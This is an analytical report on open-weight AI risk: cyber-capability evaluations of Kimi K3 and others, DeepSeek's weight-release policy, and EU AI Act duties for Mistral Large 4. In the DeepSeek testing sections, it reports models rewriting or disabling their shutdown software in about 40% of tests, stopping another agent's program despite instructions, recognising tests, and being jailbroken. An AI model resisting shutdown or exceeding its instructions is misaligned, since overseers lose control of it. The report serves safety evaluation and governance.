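The two institutes used different tasks, so their close agreement about GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity is encouraging. They may also roughly agree on V4-Pro. Clark reads AISI's results as placing it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of 5 to 8 months. The cyber figures are the relevant ones for decisions about cyber risk. For GLM-5.2, they range from about 4 months to almost 7, compared with an overall lag of about 6.

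### How far the estimates could be wrong

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that suit them best. An attacker can make that effort and also retrain the model. Better elicitation would probably shrink the measured lag.

Tests may be especially likely to underestimate K3. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the software around it doesn't pass back all of its earlier reasoning. CAISI preserved that reasoning when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on its own servers. The institutes had a week to test K3, on a hosting setup that restricted what they could run, so the estimate of 17 steps is more likely to be too low than too high.

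A larger token budget could raise or lower the estimated lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when failed tasks were rerun with 10 million tokens, though some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone. If proprietary models benefit more from extra tokens than open ones do, a small budget makes the lag look shorter than it is. AISI checked for this by giving the models 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 narrow tasks, and each open model still matched the same proprietary one. This is good evidence that the budget isn't distorting the result for narrow tasks.

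There is no such reassurance for long attacks, because AISI has only a few ranges and the joint assessment of K3 used just one. Open models have been furthest behind on long attacks, which resemble a real intrusion much more than narrow tasks do. AISI has therefore measured the lag least well on the attacks that matter most to defenders. It planned to run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 once the weights were out, which should give a better estimate than the July assessment.

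### From the first takeover to an open one

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had taken over The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second model to do so. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 runs, while a later AISI report gives 3 in 10. By late July, four publicly released proprietary models had succeeded, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Counting from mid-April, the institutes reported K3's success after 99 days, and the model became available for anyone to download after 103 days, or about three and a half months.

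That is shorter than AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, but it only measures the time between first successes, and K3 hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview. K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out between five and six months before K3's weights. Judged by average steps, K3 fits AISI's estimate well.

First successes also depend on luck. If K3's true chance of finishing were 10% per run, ten runs would produce no success about 35% of the time, and the interval would then have been longer than three and a half months. Even if its chance were only 3%, ten runs would produce at least one success 26% of the time. I would therefore treat the interval as a warning about how quickly a capability can spread, and use the average number of steps to judge how far behind an open model is.

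Three and a half months is long enough for an organisation to install the patches it has put off, and for Anthropic's partners to find and fix flaws in widely used software. It is a short time in which to replace old systems or reorganise a network. An intruder in The Last Ones advances by stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, which no single patch prevents. The companies that K3 could most plausibly attack are small and weakly defended, and few of them would have had access to Mythos Preview or staff to use it. The useful advice for them is the basic guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already gives, which they could have followed in April without a lag estimate.

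K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so K3 could be nearly incapable of the attack or nearly as good at it as the best models were in the spring. The Last Ones also doesn't test whether a model can break in or evade a security team, which may detect a failed run and shut the attacker out before another run succeeds.

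But a low success rate is also weak protection where nobody monitors use, because an attacker can keep trying. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has stored from earlier in a session, $3 for new input and $15 for output. A run that used 95 million tokens of stored input, 4 million of new input and 1 million of output would cost about $56. At one success in ten, an attacker would spend about $560 for each network taken over, which is cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time.

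Moonshot can't fix the copies that attackers already have, so it can only be more careful with the next model. In October it said it had removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

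## DeepSeek: a scaling policy for a developer that publishes weights

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, now has a policy under which it may keep a model's weights private. It published a 12-page summary of the policy on 3 December 2026. Its competitor Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 without naming any test result that would have stopped the release. DeepSeek still plans to publish weights as a rule and has not withheld those of any particular model. But if a future model reaches the world frontier in a dangerous ability, DeepSeek will have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before anyone can download the model.

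### Before the policy

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that these closely resemble the commitments companies made in Seoul that May. The signatories promised to test for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to build internal structures for safety.

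DeepSeek then published little to show that it was keeping these promises. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company tested its models for frontier risks internally. Unlike American developers, Chinese developers did not announce the results of such tests. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the system card.

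Other Chinese developers were no more open about safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them (about 31), according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno.

Given that record, the new reporting rules may matter as much as the limits on publishing weights. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, reports that DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and explain the release decision.

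### Three levels for four risks

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for manipulation in their scaling policies. DeepSeek has no separate category for AI systems that speed up AI research, which both American companies track. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also treats uncontrolled AI research as a separate risk.

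For each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned form of release reduce the risk enough. The last answer can differ between a download and a hosted service, so DeepSeek decides on each separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that permission to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or through its API doesn't automatically extend to publishing the weights.

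DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that the comparison must use like benchmarks. The result puts the model at one of three levels:

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | DeepSeek may publish after its normal evaluation |
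| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier set | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may not publish |

A red line is a limit on acceptable risk. Unlike the boundaries between the levels, it doesn't have to depend on what other models can do. According to Actualno, DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on the judgement of safety experts and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. The red lines are therefore likely to change, and experts could disagree about where to draw them.

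TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a level for each risk separately rather than from a model's overall ranking. This is sensible because a model's abilities can be uneven. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro had mixed results on general benchmarks but was strong at finding security flaws, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. A developer can't publish weights for three risks and withhold them for the fourth, so in practice the highest of the four levels determines whether the weights can be released.

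#### What L2 requires

DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly at L2 and give priority to those that still work after release, of which it has few. It filters its training data and trains the model to behave safely, both of which affect the weights themselves. For published models, it adds a model card and licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm, then monitors public reports of problems. Those additions do little against deliberate misuse, and safety training is fragile. Struppek and colleagues got past the refusals of the April version of V4-Pro in nearly every attempt.

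DeepSeek must also test an L2 model without its service-level safeguards before publishing the weights. This shows much more accurately what a downloader gets than testing the hosted chatbot would. But it is a less demanding test than the malicious fine-tuning OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

The company must also consider a staged release. The obvious way to stage the release of weights is to offer the model as a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with K3. DeepSeek would gain more from delaying the weights if it committed in advance to acting on what outside testers found.

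Finally, an L2 model needs explicit approval from DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee, which the company had not previously disclosed. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. If each group had one seat, the safety team would hold one of seven, and people who build or sell the model would hold several. Anthropic and OpenAI also leave the decision mostly to insiders, but they can withdraw a model if that decision proves wrong.

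#### When the remaining risk is too high

DeepSeek combines its test results with a model of how each harm could happen. It records the harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the AI model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with that release. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient safety margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or restrict some of the model's abilities. It may still offer the model as a hosted service.

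Withholding weights could be profitable for DeepSeek because customers who wanted the model would have to buy access from the company. But many companies chose DeepSeek because they could keep confidential data on their own machines, and Inc. Russia points out that they could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. The risk of losing these customers would give DeepSeek a reason to conclude that a safety margin exists.

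### When competitors set the level

DeepSeek's levels deal fairly well with the ratchet objection, that many small open releases can add up to a large and dangerous advance. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open model, so publishing it can't raise the best open score. Any release that raises the score is at least L2, and DeepSeek has to check it against the red lines. Recording the cumulative contribution to a risk should also help, if the committee takes it seriously.

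The weakness is at L1, where DeepSeek can publish a model without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that scores 62 on a test of cyberattack skills. The strongest open model scores 60 and the frontier is at 85, so the new model is L2. While DeepSeek is still deciding, a competitor publishes a model that scores 65. DeepSeek's model is now L1, although nothing about it has changed. If the red line corresponded to a score of 61, DeepSeek could publish the model without having checked whether it crossed that line.

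DeepSeek could reply that its model now adds little marginal risk. This is often a good argument, but comparing only the models' abilities leaves out price. OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가* gives V4-Pro's output price in August as about $0.87 per million tokens, although DeepSeek had warned of a large increase. Moonshot charged $15 per million for K3. A slightly weaker model at a seventeenth of the price could give attackers many more attempts for the same money.

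The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September raised the frontier in cyberattack capability. If DeepSeek added Astra to its reference set, a model that would have been L3 in August could have become L2 within weeks. L3 requires the documented safety margin, while the committee decides at L2. An advance in an American company's closed model could therefore loosen the rules for a Chinese open-weight model.

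Like DeepSeek, the developer of a model called Beam compares its model with other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an Open Safety Framework under which the developer rated Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. In its biological tests, the developer compared Beam with twelve open models, including K3, GLM-5.3 and V4-Pro. It used each model's recommended settings and gave all of them the same output limit, which makes the comparison fairer.

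If several developers use one another's models as references, each new release can make the next one look less significant. A red-line analysis at every level would fix most of this problem. DeepSeek could still compare a model with competitors' models to decide how much extra testing it needs, but would use only the red line to decide whether the weights are too dangerous to publish.

That would mean relying even more on a margin that DeepSeek records internally. The model card should give outsiders the main conclusions and the reasons for a release, but they can't judge whether a margin is wide enough without knowing where the red line is and how DeepSeek measured the distance to it. OpenAI left out similar information for Astra, but the omission is more serious for weights that nobody can recall. DeepSeek could publish the red-line analysis while a model is available only as a hosted service,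 leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### One model at two levels

A model's level also depends on which test DeepSeek uses. V4-Pro came out before the policy, so the levels below are illustrative, not DeepSeek's own ratings.

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The August version of V4-Pro scored 83.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.1, according to the launch comparison in OhmyNews. The 0.2-point difference is probably noise, but a model only has to match the frontier to be L3. If DeepSeek counted Fable 5 as a frontier model, it could not have published V4-Pro's weights given this result without a documented safety margin.

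Government tests suggest a much lower level. AISI found that the April version of V4-Pro performed worse than GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, on both narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks. Measured against GLM-5.2, V4-Pro would be L1. But GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the same scores might have meant L2 when DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April.

The August version also scored much higher than the April version on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, with 62.7 compared to 12.8. It may be much better at cyberattacks as well, so AISI's results can't show that the CyberGym comparison is misleading.

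Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the August version. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of both the best open-weight and the best proprietary models in every area it examined, including cyberattack. V4-Pro is L1 on that evidence, so DeepSeek would be free to publish the same weights that another set of tests would place under the strictest conditions.

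Both results could be right. Concordia AI concluded that V4-Pro can help people find and exploit vulnerabilities but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model could therefore score at the frontier on a test of the first skill and far behind it on a test of the whole attack. Which result matters more depends on the attacker. A skilled criminal group may only need help finding flaws, while a novice needs the model to do nearly everything.

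If Anthropic's filters were on when Fable 5 was tested on CyberGym, the true frontier was probably higher than 83.1. DeepSeek will often face this problem, since it can usually test competitors' proprietary models only as customers get them. Underestimating the frontier at least makes DeepSeek more cautious, because its own models move into L3 sooner.

DeepSeek could limit its own discretion by choosing the tests before it sees any results, as CAISI did when it evaluated V4-Pro, and by assigning the model the highest level that any of those tests supports. Otherwise, a company that wants to publish can always find a respectable test that puts its model at L1.

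### What outside testers found

#### Concordia AI's assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, which came out in late November. The two agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the findings, which DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia AI also has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek. Concordia AI may therefore have had an interest in keeping a client, but it published some unflattering results.

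The best-known result concerns shutdown. In tests without added guardrails, V4-Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The lower rate applies to a protected service, so people who run the weights themselves would see a rate closer to 40% unless they built similar protection.

V4-Pro was also weak against attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to its answers. Its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was also more reluctant than the April version to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly less reluctant than the other models.

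V4-Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests. Concordia AI thinks the model may make certain dual-use tasks easier, including interpreting DNA and protein sequences and laboratory troubleshooting, which was a weak point of gpt-oss.

Concordia AI warns that weaker dangerous abilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in use. This is a problem for L1, which depends on how a model's abilities compare with those of other open models. A slightly weaker model with much poorer safeguards could do more harm than the strongest one, especially through careless users who never try to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek assesses whether a model tends to use its dangerous abilities, but a poor result doesn't raise the model's level.

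The assessment came more than three months after the August release, too late to affect it. Concordia AI worked entirely through an API, so it didn't test a retrained version.

#### Fangcun AI's tests

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller and newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun used the public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek did not release this version until 17 October, so the earlier tests presumably covered the older models that Fangcun used for comparison.

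Across 34 evaluations, the new model did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

That drop is encouraging because anyone who runs the model, including on a downloaded copy, can add such an instruction. The instruction protects only against accidents, since an attacker can leave it out. Instructions also sometimes fail. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

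The 39% is close to Concordia AI's 40%, but the two figures come from different models and tests, so the match may be a coincidence. Both testers also found that the models often seemed to recognise a test, and Concordia AI saw this frequently on its shutdown benchmark. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make the measured rate too low, or it might treat the shutdown as a puzzle and resist more than usual, which would make the rate too high.

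A Fudan University study in November found the same ability in leading Chinese and Western models, including Meta's, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). This is awkward for a policy that bases release decisions on how a model behaves in tests.

Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the company wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models and had not singled out DeepSeek. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, he also argued that open weights let outsiders examine a model more closely. That is generally true, but Fangcun used only the API, so it could have run the same tests on a proprietary model. Testers would benefit much more from DeepSeek's published weights by retraining them.

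### How other Chinese developers compare

Tencent brought in outside testers earlier in the process. Fangcun and the Israeli-American safety company Alice examined its Hy4 model in November, before Tencent released the weights, according to Báo Mới. This is the right order for an open-weight model, because Tencent could still have withheld the weights if the results had been bad.

Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Moonshot says it tried something similar with K3.1 Pro. Such changes remain in the downloaded weights, though retraining may undo them.

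All three companies seem to have made these decisions model by model. DeepSeek has gone further by saying in advance what would make it keep weights private. Z.ai may be moving in the same direction. In September it worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, and it was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the 2024 summit.

### What Chinese authorities require

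DeepSeek's policy is an internal framework, and its own committee gives the approvals. Chinese rules have so far mainly covered online services offered to the public inside China. According to Actualno, companies that published weights on international platforms treated the weights as research tools and a way to catch up with American competitors.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services. A note in Georgetown University's English translation expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

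China also has a pre-deployment filing system for AI. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba found the system opaque to developers, and that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks. CoinCentral mostly covers cryptocurrency, so its account of the exemptions needs to be checked against the rules. If it is accurate, a developer could face less scrutiny for releasing weights than for offering a chatbot, even though it can shut down the chatbot but can't recall the weights.

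Official concern has grown since then. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around safeguards and resist shutdown. In November, the Chinese government said that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival.

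China's leader, Xi Jinping, has so far backed both openness and control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he called for encouraging open source at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that the second of the speech's four points was about risk awareness and keeping AI controllable. Beijing could cite the speech to justify either more open releases or new limits on them.

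If the government did decide on limits, it could use DeepSeek's levels as a template, but regulators would need red lines they could check. Shared test methods would help them do so. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before a summit in Shenzhen in November that China and the United States would exchange methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither government mentioned the exchange in its statement after the summit.

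## Mistral Large 4 and the European Union's rules

DeepSeek wrote its own red lines and can change them. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models have legal duties under the AI Act, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. On 29 October, Mistral AI, a Paris company, published the weights of Mistral Large 4. Mistral concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, but it's unclear whether the strictest duties apply to it.

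### Which models count as a systemic risk

The Act covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Their developers must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, in most cases, document the model for regulators and companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of far-reaching harm that comes specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

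Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition). The law firm Steptoe (2024) explains that the developer of a model above this threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model even if the developer hasn't notified the Commission about it.

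The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including against deliberate misuse, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and intrusion. The Act's open-source exemption lifts only some of the basic documentation duties, and it doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. This exclusion makes sense because publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it but doesn't make it less useful to an attacker.

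Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights, of which roughly 52 billion are active at a time, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active weight for each token of training text. By this rule, the model would cross the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model, and reinforcement learning would add to the total. Mistral's documents don't state how the model is classified. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, the documentation page for the previous model, lists that model only as a "General Purpose AI Model".

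Even if Large 4 exceeds the threshold, Mistral could contest the presumption. The company says the model leads Western open-weight models on a general index but trails Chinese ones, so it could argue that Large 4 does not match the most advanced models.

That argument exposes a weakness in the definition. If systemic risk depends on matching the frontier, a model that qualified in April might no longer qualify in November, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The computing threshold partly corrects for this because it doesn't move when competitors release better models. But the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules want the Commission to update it. They assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have the stricter duties and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Their concern about overloading regulators is reasonable for hosted models,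 but for published weights it would be safer to exempt models that fall below a fixed level of danger than models that have merely fallen behind the frontier.

### A scaling policy backed by law

The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Zacherl (2025), who helped draft the code as a vice-chair, reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta did not. Meta has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

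The Code's safety and security chapter works much like a scaling policy. Each signatory writes a framework covering at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation

DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four risks. For each one, the developer sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the unredacted framework.

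The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for safeguards that attackers get around. Otherwise it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, for example by restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model.

The developer still chooses the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. The Code requires it to defend these choices to the Commission, which can challenge poor ones, but sets no common level of danger at which every developer must stop.

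The developer does so in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the release in detail and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's public announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not name any result that would have kept the model off the market. If OpenAI offers Astra in the Union and follows the Code, the AI Office should have a fuller explanation. The report also includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can check whether the scores mean what the developer claims.

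But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. It can accept the full version up to 15 business days late from a developer acting in good faith. The interim report must explain the decision to release, but the full test results can come later. A three-week delay matters little for a hosted model, because the developer can still change or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the AI Office may not see those results until people around the world have copies that the developer can't withdraw.

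The Code also requires outside evaluators, who should get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while AISI and CAISI had one week for Kimi K3. A developer can skip outside evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already on the market. It can also skip them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

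### How the Code treats published weights

The Code does not ban publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model, but several of its provisions have a different effect once a developer does so.

#### Safeguards and monitoring

The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer plans to release the model, and it lists retraining as one of the attacks to consider. Testers must also be as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. If those attackers could retrain the model, the developer should run a test similar to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

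This is a demanding standard for an open release, because tampering defeated the refusals of every open-weight model that Hossain and colleagues tested. A developer therefore has to show that the model is safe enough without refusals, for example because it lacks the dangerous ability.

The Code lists staged access, including keeping the weights private at first, as one possible safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a broader version, in which developers would decide how openly to release a model based on demonstrated safety and the threats it might face.

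After release, developers must monitor the model and report incidents. The first report is due within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A host can find evidence in its own records, but a developer that published the weights may never learn that an attacker used its model, so the reporting period may never start. The Code suggests watching public forums, software repositories and known malware, which will catch some such cases.

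#### Security against theft

A developer must protect the weights until it publishes or deletes them. The duty doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption seems sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

However, the exemption means that a strong open release by one developer can end the security duty for others. The Code is also unclear about which capabilities count. A model might be weaker than Kimi K3 overall but better at one kind of attack, which would still make it worth stealing. It is safer to read the exemption as covering only models that are weaker in every dangerous ability.

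The Code treats each version of a model separately for this comparison, so a company that publishes a general version must keep protecting a specialised one unless a more capable model is already available to download.

#### Comparison with a model already judged safe

A "similarly safe or safer" model must score no higher than a reference model, apart from negligible or minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. Its developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Such a model doesn't need outside evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Siméon Campos called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

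The Code sets stricter conditions for a reference model than DeepSeek's L1 comparison, which doesn't require anyone to have judged the reference model safe. Under the Code, the reference model must have gone through the full risk process or have been on the market before July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The developer must also know the model in detail, so having a competitor's weights isn't enough if the developer knows too little about the competitor's safeguards and design.

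The rule should also stop a developer from using its hosted model to justify publishing the same weights. The published copy has the same capabilities but lacks the service-level safeguards, and the Code requires developers to consider differences in safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The six months help little if the developer has already published the weights, which it cannot recall. A developer planning an open release would do better to complete the full process even if it qualifies for the exemption.

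### What Mistral published

Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview through its API on 6 October and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on Hugging Face on the 29th. The licence allows retraining and commercial use, but a company needs a separate licence to offer the model to others as a service. Because of that restriction, Large 4 might not qualify for the open-source exemption even if it poses no systemic risk.

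If it does pose one, the duties probably applied from the preview onward, since offering a model through an API puts it on the market. Mistral would have had to complete its framework by 22 September and deliver a Model Report, or an interim one, on 6 October. It should then have updated its risk assessment before publishing the weights. The Code requires this order for a "deliberate change to a model", and Mistral could argue that publication is not such a change because it affects only who has access. But the Code lists the release strategy, and how easily others can remove safeguards, among the sources of risk. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which favours a new assessment.

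The preview came 17 working days before publication, which is slightly less time than the Code suggests for an evaluation. Outside testers could have started earlier by private arrangement. Mistral had committed to publishing the weights that month, as Moonshot had with K3, so it had little time to act on a bad result.

Mistral's main public safety figure for Large 4 is a 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests, which the company calls the highest measured among open models. Mistral ran the tests itself, and the figure applies only to the model as released. A score after malicious fine-tuning would be much more informative.

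Mistral also says it adapted the safeguards to the risk of real attacks and designed them to distinguish defensive from offensive work. Mistral gives a specialised version only to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. According to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing the cyber abilities of open and closed models. This testing is useful, but it isn't an outside evaluation of Large 4 before release.

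Outsiders can't conclude from this limited evidence that Mistral broke the rules. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may have documents that the public hasn't seen. Mistral could at least tell users whether it treats Large 4 as a systemic-risk model. The Commission could settle the question in the list of such models that the Act requires it to publish.

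### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

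The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, which is 0.5% of the €3 billion Mistral raised from investors in September. A fine of that size probably wouldn't deter a well-funded developer, so an order to restrict the model would be the greater threat.

The Commission began by asking for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the companies that received these, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.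 The other group went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So far, the Commission seems to have used its powers only to ask questions, with no known fine or restriction on a general-purpose model.

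That is a slow start given the events of the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, shortly before the powers took effect. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". Researchers and campaigners had written to the Commission asking it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But the Commission needs good evidence before it restricts a model, especially since the Trump administration has been attacking the EU's digital rules.

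Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models shortly before enforcement began. In July 2025, the leading drafters of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has set up a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because a Model Report contains only what the developer chose to test and disclose.

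### After the copies have spread

If the Commission found that Large 4 posed an unacceptable risk, it could order Mistral to take down the files and stop offering the model. Mistral could end its licences with companies that host the model, and most European businesses would probably stop using it. These changes would reduce accidents and careless use, and keep some inexperienced attackers from finding an easy way to run the model.

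It would do little to stop an attacker who already has a copy. Mistral's examples show Large 4 running on eight processors, which would cost about $24 an hour at an assumed $3 per processor. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3. Pressure on hosting companies would therefore be even less effective against misuse of Large 4 than of K3, because more attackers can afford to run Large 4 themselves.

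A restriction would work much better during a preview, while the developer still controls every copy. For Large 4, the AI Office would have had 23 days. Its team is small, so it probably can't complete a full evaluation in that time, but it could check whether the developer had tested a retrained version and ask for a delay if not. The Code would help more if it required developers to submit the full Model Report, with all test results, some weeks before publishing weights.

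#### Responsibility for modified models

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The Code's transparency chapter then limits their documentation duties to the changes they made and refers signatories to Commission guidelines. This arrangement suits a company that adapts Large 4 for medical work, for example, because the company knows what it changed and Mistral may not know that the new version exists.

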